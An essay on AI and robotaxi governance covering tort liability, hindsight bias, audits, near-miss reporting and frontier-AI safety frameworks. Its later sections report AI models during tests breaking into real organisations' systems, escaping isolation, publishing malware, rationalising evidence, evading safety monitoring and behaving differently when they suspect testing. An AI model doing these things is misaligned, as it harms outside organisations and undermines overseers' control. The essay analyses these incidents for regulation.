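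Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the decision to release a dangerous model as careless in itself. He argues that society tolerates the risks of unnecessary car trips but has no similar custom for risky AI releases. He also worries that a developer that must pay for any misuse has a strong reason to refuse useful requests, such as one for code that has many good uses and one harmful one, because most of the benefit of helping goes to other people. Weil would subsidize such benefits. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could target the subsidies precisely enough, and he seems right, since they would have to apply to particular kinds of answer.

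### Charging for the catastrophe that didn't happen

Strict liability does not address harms too large to pay for. Weil (2024) recognises this in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* and proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. These would apply when a system did limited harm in a way that suggested it could easily have done far more.

In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. Compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion, so it awards each participant another $20 million.

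More than 99% of that award is for harm that never occurred. A court setting the award would have to examine how dangerous it was to deploy the system, which is much closer to judging precautions than to counting injuries. Weil admits that such a risk is hard to estimate, but points out that a regulator has to estimate it too, without the evidence from a real failure.

A $2 billion award is right only if every equally risky deployment leads to a lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the award has to be $20 billion, which the developer may be unable to pay. Weil makes a similar point about "warning shots", the smaller harms that reveal a larger danger. Punitive damages can cover harms up to the largest insurable amount multiplied by the number of warning shots per catastrophe. If that insurable amount were $10 billion, 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe would let damages cover a $10 trillion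 catastrophe, but ten would let them cover only a $100 billion one. Nobody knows which ratio is closer to the truth.

Developers might also learn to prevent the smaller harms without preventing the catastrophe. Weil acknowledged this in the comments on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and would make damages depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm is tied to the larger risk. Existing law is also an obstacle, because courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards many times larger than the compensation, such as the 200-to-one award in the drug-trial example.

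### What developers choose to find out

Shavell's first condition seems to favour liability for frontier AI, because the developers know much more than any government. But Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages them from investigating and disclosing risks. A company that finds a danger in testing has created evidence against itself. This matters more for AI than for cars, because outsiders depend on AI developers to discover the dangers.

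He suggests several partial remedies. Legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that failed to hire independent evaluators. Courts could let a jury infer carelessness when a model plainly malfunctions, such as by encouraging a user to commit suicide, so that the victim's family wouldn't need evidence from inside the company about its testing. The system's decision would then be evidence of missing precautions. Families would still have reason to seek the inside evidence, because proof of serious wrongdoing can increase the damages. One lawsuit he cites alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week.

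Ramakrishnan nevertheless concludes that developers need to be regulated before harm occurs, with independent parties empowered to check their work. In 2024 he wrote that such regulation might be premature, but he now thinks dangerous capabilities are emerging. According to Weil's reply, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gave liability a supporting role, mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrived.

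Weil still puts liability first, but his recent proposals involve a good deal of inspection. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would examine their safety work and charge more for risky or secretive practices. He prefers insurers to auditors whom the developers choose and pay, because an insurer loses money if it is too lenient. He cites IIHS, the insurer-funded body that checked Waymo's crash record, as a sign that this incentive can produce honest safety ratings.

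Weil concedes that for the most extreme risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, since it would go bankrupt along with its client. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and would keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums don't reflect. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. That would put more money behind each judgment and give every developer a reason to care about its rivals' precautions. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes covering risks beyond the reach of ordinary insurance with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens.

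## Can past precautions be judged fairly and measured?

Insurers, courts and regulators often examine a company's precautions only after something has gone wrong. By then they know the outcome, which the company didn't know when it chose those precautions. For example, anyone who reviews the Waymo's speed in Santa Monica already knows that a girl was about to run out.

### One decision, judged before and after a flood

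In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how much this knowledge matters. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording about a city that had built a drawbridge. Keeping an operator there through the winter would cost $100,000 a year. The operator could raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river and cause a flood, which would do about $1 million of damage. Hiring one was therefore worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

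One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing and decided whether to hire the operator. The others heard almost the same evidence at a trial. In their version, the city had hired nobody, a barge and ice had jammed under the bridge, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. The judge told them to consider only what the city could have known when it decided. The judge also warned some of them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone.

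| Group | People | Would hire the operator, or held the city liable |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | 25 | 24% |
| After the flood | 26 | 58% |
| After the flood, with the warning | 25 | 56% |

Three-quarters of the first group thought the precaution wasn't worth its cost, and most of the others found the city negligent for reaching the same conclusion. The warning made almost no difference.

The sample was small, and the students decided alone, without a jury's discussion. Kamin and Rachlinski also point out that the mistake could be in the judgments made beforehand, because people may underestimate a disaster that hasn't happened yet. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, though never the height of the new bridge. So the experiment shows that the flood changed people's verdict, but not which verdict was right.

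People tend to think an event was more foreseeable once it has happened (hindsight bias). They can also judge a decision by its result even when they know the exact odds (outcome bias). Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, told 20 students about a doctor who went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died.

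A patient's death might make people suspect that the doctor had overlooked something, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles, which leave nothing to overlook. In one, a man gave up a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, his choice scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. They rated the decision 1.78 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. Only 44 people thought the outcome shouldn't count, and even they rated the decision higher when the operation succeeded.

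Across studies, hindsight bias is real but modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of only 0.17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies. If people's estimates follow a bell curve, about 65% of those who know the outcome would give a higher estimate than the average person who doesn't. The effect was smaller for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions. Studies that tried to reduce the bias did not find smaller effects than other studies.

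Professional training may not reduce hindsight bias much. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 experiment with 84 German judges, in which those who knew the outcome thought the harm was more foreseeable and found negligence more often. Earlier results for judges were mixed, and not every study finds an effect on verdicts. In an experiment reported in *The Detrimental Effect of Hindsight, Culpable Causation, and Gender Biases*, hindsight raised people's estimates of the probability of harm but didn't change their views on negligence.

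Automated cars may also be judged more harshly than human drivers. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, gave 967 American trial judges descriptions of an accident involving either a self-driving car or a human driver. The judges assigned more responsibility to the self-driving car for the same accident and awarded more money for the same injuries.

### Two careless drivers and one child

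Philosophers call a version of this problem moral luck, a term Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made famous in 1976. In one of Nagel's examples, a lorry driver neglects to have his brakes checked and then hits a child. If no child had run into the road, the driver would have been just as careless, but hardly anyone would have blamed him. Nagel thought this conflicts with the belief that people are to blame only for what they can control, and he saw no easy way to give up either that belief or the habit of blaming the unlucky driver more. Williams, who was more interested in the driver's own feelings, argued that even a blameless driver who kills a child will feel a kind of regret that a bystander won't.

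Most people seem to accept Nagel's principle of control when they can directly compare two cases that differ only in outcome. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń describe a farmer who spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers. In one version the season stays dry, and in the other a flood kills a worker and his two children. Among people who read only one version, those who read about the flood thought the farmer more negligent. When another group read both versions, about 80% rated the two farmers equally negligent, but only about half thought they deserved equal punishment.

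This suggests that regulators could base the size of a fine partly on the harm, as many people think they should. But if two robotaxi companies skip the same test and only one company's car hits a child, both companies should have to run the test.

Kneer and Skoczeń also found that expert testimony worked better than a warning. When an expert testified that the chance of a flood had been 5%, the difference in negligence ratings was no longer statistically significant. A vehicle regulator could get a similar figure by requiring the company to estimate each risk before launch, and could later judge the company against that estimate. The estimate would need checking, because a company could protect itself by understating the risk.

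Another remedy is to hide the outcome from the people judging. Palo Alto University's summary describes a proposal to give expert witnesses in medical cases only the information the doctor had at the time. This should be easier with automated cars, because they record their drives. An investigator could cut the Santa Monica recording just before the girl appears, mix it with clips of ordinary trips past schools, and ask experienced drivers how fast the car should be going in each. The drivers might recognise a crash that had been in the news, but the method would work for most others. Showing them the whole video could bias them, since Harley, Connolly and Bernstein, in *Hindsight bias and law*, list visual evidence as a possible source of hindsight bias.

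### When an accident is fair evidence

Thinking worse of a company after an accident is sometimes justified. In *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) argue that people who don't know how careful someone was may reasonably infer carelessness from a bad result. *Hindsight Evidence*, a Columbia Law Review article, similarly treats outcomes as possible evidence about the quality of a decision.

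Suppose half of 100 companies skip a precaution, and skipping it raises the chance of an accident from 1% to 2%. If a company has an accident, the chance that it skipped the precaution rises from one-half to two-thirds. That is a good reason to open an inquiry. But once investigators know from the company's records that it took the precaution, the accident is no longer evidence that it didn't. The accident may still show that the risk was greater than anyone had thought, which matters for what companies should do next.

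A regulator that waited for accidents would, on average, investigate only one of the 50 careless companies in this example. The other 49 would carry on as before, and the one investigated would be judged by people who knew about the harm. Opening inquiries only after harm is therefore too lenient on most careless companies and may be too harsh on the unlucky ones. When Waymo's cars passed school buses, NHTSA avoided the first problem by investigating before any child had been hit.

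### Whether a short gap predicts a crash

To judge precautions before anyone is hurt, a regulator needs to know which kinds of driving lead to harm. Safety engineers use leading indicators, which are measurements, such as following distance, meant to predict harm before it happens. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the European Commission sent the UN's drafting group tests of some of these indicators. The tests used SHRP2, a large collection of recordings of American volunteers driving their own cars, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes.

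The Commission measured how well each indicator distinguished crashes from normal driving. Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle in front, scored 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. Each score is the area under a curve that plots the share of crashes caught against the share of normal driving wrongly flagged, at every possible warning threshold. A score of 0.883 for headway means that if someone picked one crash and one stretch of normal driving at random, and guessed that the one with the shorter gap was the crash, they would be right about 88% of the time. A coin toss would score 0.5, and a perfect indicator would score 1.

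Those are good scores, but crashes are so rare that most warnings would still be false alarms. An indicator with a score of 0.883 might catch 80% of crashes while flagging 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 contains a crash, then among a million stretches the indicator would catch 8 of the 10 crashes and flag about 200,000 stretches without a crash. A flagged stretch would be about 16 times as likely as an unflagged one to contain a crash, but its chance would still be only one in 25,000. A regulator could reasonably use such an indicator to compare fleets over thousands of trips, but not to fault a single drive.

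It also matters when the researchers measure the gap. A car that is about to hit another car is bound to be close to it, so a short gap in the last second may only show that a crash has begun. To show that keeping a longer gap is a useful precaution, researchers would have to compare drivers' usual gaps with their crashes in later months. Predicting who will crash in this way is harder than telling crashes from normal driving.

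SHRP2 also studied human drivers. People who follow too closely crash partly because they react slowly or look away, and an automated car may be able to follow at the same distance with less risk. Its worst mistakes may have nothing to do with following distance. A Waymo that drove past a stopped school bus, into floodwater or through a closed lane could have had no car in front of it.

If a regulator relied on one indicator, companies would have a reason to improve that number and neglect everything else. TRL, a British transport research organisation, recommends combining leading indicators with lagging ones, which count harm that has already happened.

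Waymo's fleet is now large enough to test some of these indicators properly. At its recent pace, it has around ten injury crashes a month. A regulator with the company's data could rank streets by how often the cars brake hard in one year, then check whether the streets with the most frequent hard braking have more injury crashes per mile the following year. If they don't, hard braking is a poor guide to injuries, at least for comparing streets.

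### Safety plans on paper

Leading indicators mostly describe what the car does. Organisational precautions are harder to measure, and regulators often ask companies to describe their own. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer (2003) called this management-based regulation. They pointed out that a regulator can intervene when a company plans, when it acts, or when the results appear. A rule about brakes governs how the company acts, and a limit on injuries governs results. Management-based regulation governs planning by requiring the company to study its risks and write a plan for controlling them. Coglianese and Lazer thought this worked best when companies differ too much for one rule to suit them all and results are hard to measure. Both conditions hold for automated driving, at least for rare disasters, and the UN's safety management systems are a clear example of this kind of regulation.

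Judging companies by their precautions could lead them to write plans that nobody uses. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, members of Congress noticed that the official response plans of BP and three other oil companies for the Gulf of Mexico mentioned protecting walruses, which don't live there.

Even so, planning rules can reduce harm. Lori Bennear (2007) studied about 31,000 American factories, some of them in the 14 states that required plans for reducing toxic chemicals. Many of these laws didn't require factories to carry out their plans. Factories subject to the planning laws still cut their toxic releases by nearly 30% more than she would have expected without the laws, though the effect faded after about six years. The factories reported their own releases, so some of the improvement could have come from changes in reporting rather than lower releases.

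A California rule shows that the effect of an inspection can depend on what inspectors check. Since 1991 the state has required employers to keep a written programme for preventing injuries. John Mendeloff and colleagues at RAND (2012) found that inspectors often looked no further than the document. When inspectors did look further, and cited employers for failing to train workers, correct hazards or investigate accidents, injury rates at those workplaces fell by more than 20% over the next two years. Some of the fall may have been luck, because a workplace inspected after an unusually bad year would probably have improved anyway.

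These results are encouraging for frequent harms such as workplace injuries, but they are weaker evidence about disasters, which are too rare for researchers to compare companies with and without a plan in the same way.

### Audits, random checks and near-misses

Independent audits can show whether a company follows its plan, but it matters who pays the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit. The factories also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

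European carmakers have traditionally chosen and paid the organisations that test their vehicles for approval, which creates the same conflict of interest. Assigning auditors of safety management systems at random would help, if enough people had the skills to do the audits.

Random safety inspections also reduce injuries. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state had randomly picked for a safety inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards, and their injuries cost 26% less. Because the state chose at random, a run of bad luck before the inspection can't explain the improvement, though it might in the RAND study.

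Random checks also reduce hindsight bias, since most of the conduct they find has hurt nobody. Because there are few robotaxi companies, a regulator would do better to check random drives than random companies. Suppose it reviews 200 recorded trips past schools at drop-off time. If the cars approach too fast on 1% of such trips, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. For a fault that appears on one trip in 10,000, the chance is only 2%, so random checks are good for finding bad habits but will usually miss rare faults.

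Near-misses are a better way to find rare faults because the regulator can look for them directly. They are also more common than crashes. The SHRP2 data have nearly four near-crashes for every crash, so counting both gives almost five times as many events as counting crashes alone. This helps only if near-crashes and crashes have similar causes.

People may judge near-misses too leniently for the same reason they judge crashes too harshly. If a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, Baron and Hershey's results suggest that the good outcome will make the decision to pass look better than it was. A regulator should ask what would have happened if a child had stepped out.

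Companies may also hide near-misses if reporting them leads to punishment. American aviation partly addresses this problem by letting pilots report their mistakes confidentially to NASA. If they report promptly, the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that didn't cause an accident. A similar rule for robotaxis could spare a company a fine for a fault it reported promptly, while still requiring it to fix the fault. The regulator would also have to check the fix, as NHTSA is now doing with Waymo's school-bus recall.

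Automated cars could make reporting easier, because their software can flag near-misses without anyone having to confess. But a car that never detects a pedestrian won't flag that it nearly hit her. An auditor would need a random sample of the original camera and sensor recordings, and a way to search them that doesn't rely on the company's software.

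## Does the answer carry over to frontier AI models?

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs of its Claude models and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April and reports that the two organisations the company could reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic had the records all along but generally reviewed only a sample. It began the search two days after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test.

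### The same incidents, judged both ways

In each run, Claude had to break into a made-up company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Developers use such exercises to learn how much a model could help a hacker, so they switch off the filters that block hacking in released versions. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other.

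In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs by four models. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious, according to its 9 September assessment.

The company did badly on the precaution test. Its July post lists several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking the connection before the runs and watching the runs as they happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment. The company now asks outside testers to verify before every exercise that the environment is sealed, and to confirm that the exercise has a solution. It also wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "do not use the internet". If a model is told only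 that there is no internet and someone leaves the connection open, the model has a false belief and no rule to follow.

The crisis test concerns what each model did once there were signs that its target was real. The table covers the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

| Model | How it read the signs | What it did | What happened in replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Carried on in all four runs | Attacked much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised it |
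| Claude Mythos 5 | Explained them away | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed | Stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | At first took the internet for a replica, then realised its mistake | Stopped | Usually carried on |

For the replays, Anthropic restarted a model partway through the recorded run, sometimes changed the evidence in front of it, and watched what it did next. Scanlon and colleagues did something similar when they put Waymo's software into reconstructed crashes, but nobody can do this with a human driver. Without the replays, anyone judging the research model by its real run would have praised it for stopping, when it had probably been lucky.

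The replays also changed Anthropic's verdict on the incidents. In July it had blamed the set-up more than the models' aims or judgement, calling the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It had believed the models' repeated statements that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew this verdict. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer outputs without the history of the exercise, were much more likely to take them for signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the models had read the evidence in whatever way let them continue (biased reasoning) and had been willing to do harm to finish a task (recklessness).

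So the company's account of the crisis changed within six weeks, while its account of the missing precautions changed very little. In the Santa Monica crash, by contrast, the braking was easier to check than the precautions, because investigators can tell whether a car braked late without knowing what its software had inferred. To judge whether Claude acted badly, investigators had to form a view on what it had reason to believe, which took replays, follow-up questions and measurements of the model's internal activity. Few regulators could do this work without the company's help.

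The models' conduct still matters, because AI agents can't always be isolated. Anthropic thinks that none of the incidents would have happened in an isolated environment, which is surely right. But on 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests, in which the testers had deliberately given it access. Most of an agent's useful work also requires a connection to real systems.

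The model's conduct comes from its training, just as a car's braking comes from earlier engineering, but the link is harder to trace. The NTSB could attribute Uber's late braking in Tempe to a one-second pause that engineers had added. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause, but it did find weak precautions. By the spring of 2026 it was producing training exercises faster than it could vet them, and some rewarded cheating. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of the exercises for problems. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

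To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 exercises that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems and tried to evade safety monitoring, and it did both more than the company's ordinary models. This makes it plausible, but does not prove, that poor vetting contributed to the real incidents.

Newer models do somewhat better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, and Claude Opus 5 each did so about 30% of the time. Staged tests like this one are limited because models often suspect they are being tested and may behave differently when they are not.

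### OpenAI's incidents and the late notice to Australia

The OpenAI models that prompted Anthropic's search had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test, and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI took better precautions than Anthropic in one respect, because it had isolated its test. But its models arguably behaved worse, since they broke out while Anthropic's used a connection that was already open. Anthropic drew this contrast in July, before concluding that its own models were discounting the evidence available to them.

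Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. One involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 19 June an agent working inside OpenAI without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records.

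Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for public tip-offs, and nobody there looked at the message for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to get from that inbox to the prime minister's office. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports Anthony Albanese's complaint about the delay.

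The agency waited 83 days for OpenAI's email. For up to 54 days, the company apparently didn't know what its agent had done, and for the other 29 it knew but hadn't told the agency. A legal reporting deadline would shorten only the 29 days, but shortening the 54 would take monitoring, an organisational precaution. Nobody lost much, so a regulator who considered only harm would have found little to object to.

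### How a safety framework works

Frontier developers set out many of their precautions in safety frameworks, which generally work in four steps:

1. The company names a risk, for example that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold, which is usually a level of ability. A model might cross it by giving serious help to a person with only basic scientific training.
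3. It tests each new model against the threshold. Specialists may question the model, or novices may attempt a harmless but related task with and without its help.
4. If the model crosses the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place, such as filters on dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework follows this pattern closely. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

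The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". It covers similar dangers and adds models that could manipulate people on a large scale and models that might resist human control.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now relies less on fixed triggers. Under the current version, 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, the company publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models and keeps a public list of safety goals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, resembles a safety case. In one chapter, the company argues through eight claims that models are unlikely to do catastrophic harm on their own initiative, then lists ways the argument could be wrong. The report's conclusions are expressed in words such as "low" and "very unlikely", so two readers could agree with them and have quite different probabilities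 in mind.

The safety goals are more concrete. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal the company set itself in February 2026, to build an internal method for getting past its own weapons filters. The method had to find weaknesses at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who do this for rewards. Anthropic compared the method with the outsiders' work itself and declared the goal met in October, three months early.

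A framework can also look sound while one of its safeguards is failing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary on the report at ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in one of its filters for chemical and biological dangers. The company deserves some credit for disclosing the gap, but a regulator who had read only the framework during those months would have thought the safeguard was working.

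The summer's incidents were about what models chose to do, which capability thresholds mostly don't measure. A model's hacking skill doesn't determine whether it stops when it reaches a real company, and Anthropic's models used only basic methods. The harm also came from testing itself, since all four Anthropic incidents happened during the kind of exercise developers run to find out whether a model is dangerous.

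### What the law requires before and after

Several governments have written parts of these frameworks into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They have 30 days to publish and justify any material change to the framework. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

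New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

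The EU's AI Act gives its regulator more power. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and, if necessary, have the model restricted or withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

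A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, gives developers one way to comply with the Act. Signatories write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each covered model around the time of its release. The code's deadlines for a first report on an incident range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, to 15 days for serious damage to health or property.

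At the federal level, the United States has only voluntary commitments, set out in the September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters. A company that missed the deadline would not be breaking any law.

Neither the three state laws nor the accord requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model, so all of them are closer to American self-certification than to type approval. The AI Office's power to withdraw a model makes it look more like NHTSA, which can order recalls.

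The Medicare breach shows how much reporting rules depend on how they define a reportable incident. If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days of recording the breach, its deadline would have been 27 August, two weeks before it wrote. With a 72-hour limit, the deadline would have been 15 August. But SB 53 mostly limits critical incidents to those that involve death, injury or the start of a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The Medicare breach and Anthropic's four incidents probably fit none of these descriptions. Even if the breach had counted, OpenAI would have had to report it to an office in California, not to the agency in Canberra.

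The European code does name cybersecurity breaches, so it might cover a similar case in Europe, but it is less clear whether the Act applies to an agent that a company uses only internally. NHTSA's crash-reporting order has the same weakness as SB 53, as Waymo's school-bus violations showed. Collecting reports of near-misses would help with both.

### Companies that write their own rules

The American laws mainly hold a company to its own framework, so a company that promises less has fewer legal obligations. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause developing or releasing a model if its safeguards weren't ready, whatever its rivals did. It then dropped the commitment to pause alone, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. OpenAI's framework has a related clause that allows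 it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

The argument is somewhat persuasive, because one company's restraint does little to reduce a danger that several companies can create. But it supports rules that bind every company much better than it supports having no binding rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since moved toward that position. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits, and outside evaluators embedded in each company, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself.

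On 30 November he also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company can therefore still pause without a rule requiring it, but it chose when to do so and can choose when to resume. It also plans a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*).

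Frameworks can also change in less visible ways. Anthropic's archive shows that three new versions of its policy took effect in the ten weeks to 8 July. The August risk report lists updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Some revision is reasonable, because the company wrote the early thresholds before anyone had seen the models they describe. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision made a threshold more accurate or just more convenient for the company.

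#### What METR found

The best evidence on how well a company applies its own rules comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times and has twice examined the section on automated research.

METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from that source. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and poorly framed, and the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had since appeared. It judged the company's reasoning separately from the result, as a fair reviewer of precautions should, though the students in the drawbridge experiment found this hard to do.

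The August report addressed a more consequential question: whether AI assistance had doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improve, which is one of Anthropic's thresholds. The public report described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a higher figure considered plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of the time was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

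Later measurements show how hard it is to apply such a threshold. By October 2026, METR's main analysis put the pace at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how hard the test questions were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. A company that wanted to stay under the threshold could therefore choose a method that kept it there without being dishonest.

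Opinions also differed on whether the threshold had been crossed. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it had, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the new model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. A day later, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is going. Expected progress is the more sensible basis for a precaution, because a warning that comes only after the danger has arrived leaves no time to prepare.

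Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of a separate review of the chapter on misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic removed nothing and that their conclusions didn't change.

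Anthropic's reason for the redactions may well be sound, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research is dangerous, unlike publishing a braking distance. A public regulator bound by confidentiality could see the evidence without publishing it, which would solve most of the problem. The Gujarat experiment on pollution audits suggests that who chooses the reviewer would also matter, and so far Anthropic has chosen its own reviewer, METR.

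To its credit, the company has published a good deal that no law required. Mowshowitz, a critic who had been sceptical of the reports, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he changed his mind because they revealed so many of the company's mistakes, on the condition that it wasn't leaving out the worst ones. A rule like the one in aviation for pilots who report their own errors would encourage AI developers to keep making such disclosures.

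### Where the comparison with cars holds and where it fails

Much of the comparison applies to frontier models. The same flaw can appear in many copies of a model at once, as it can in a fleet of robotaxis. Remedies can also be too narrow. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic added a test for exercises with an accidental internet connection and no legitimate solution. That should catch a repeat, but the next incident may be quite different, just as robotaxis' problems with floodwater differ from their problems with school buses.

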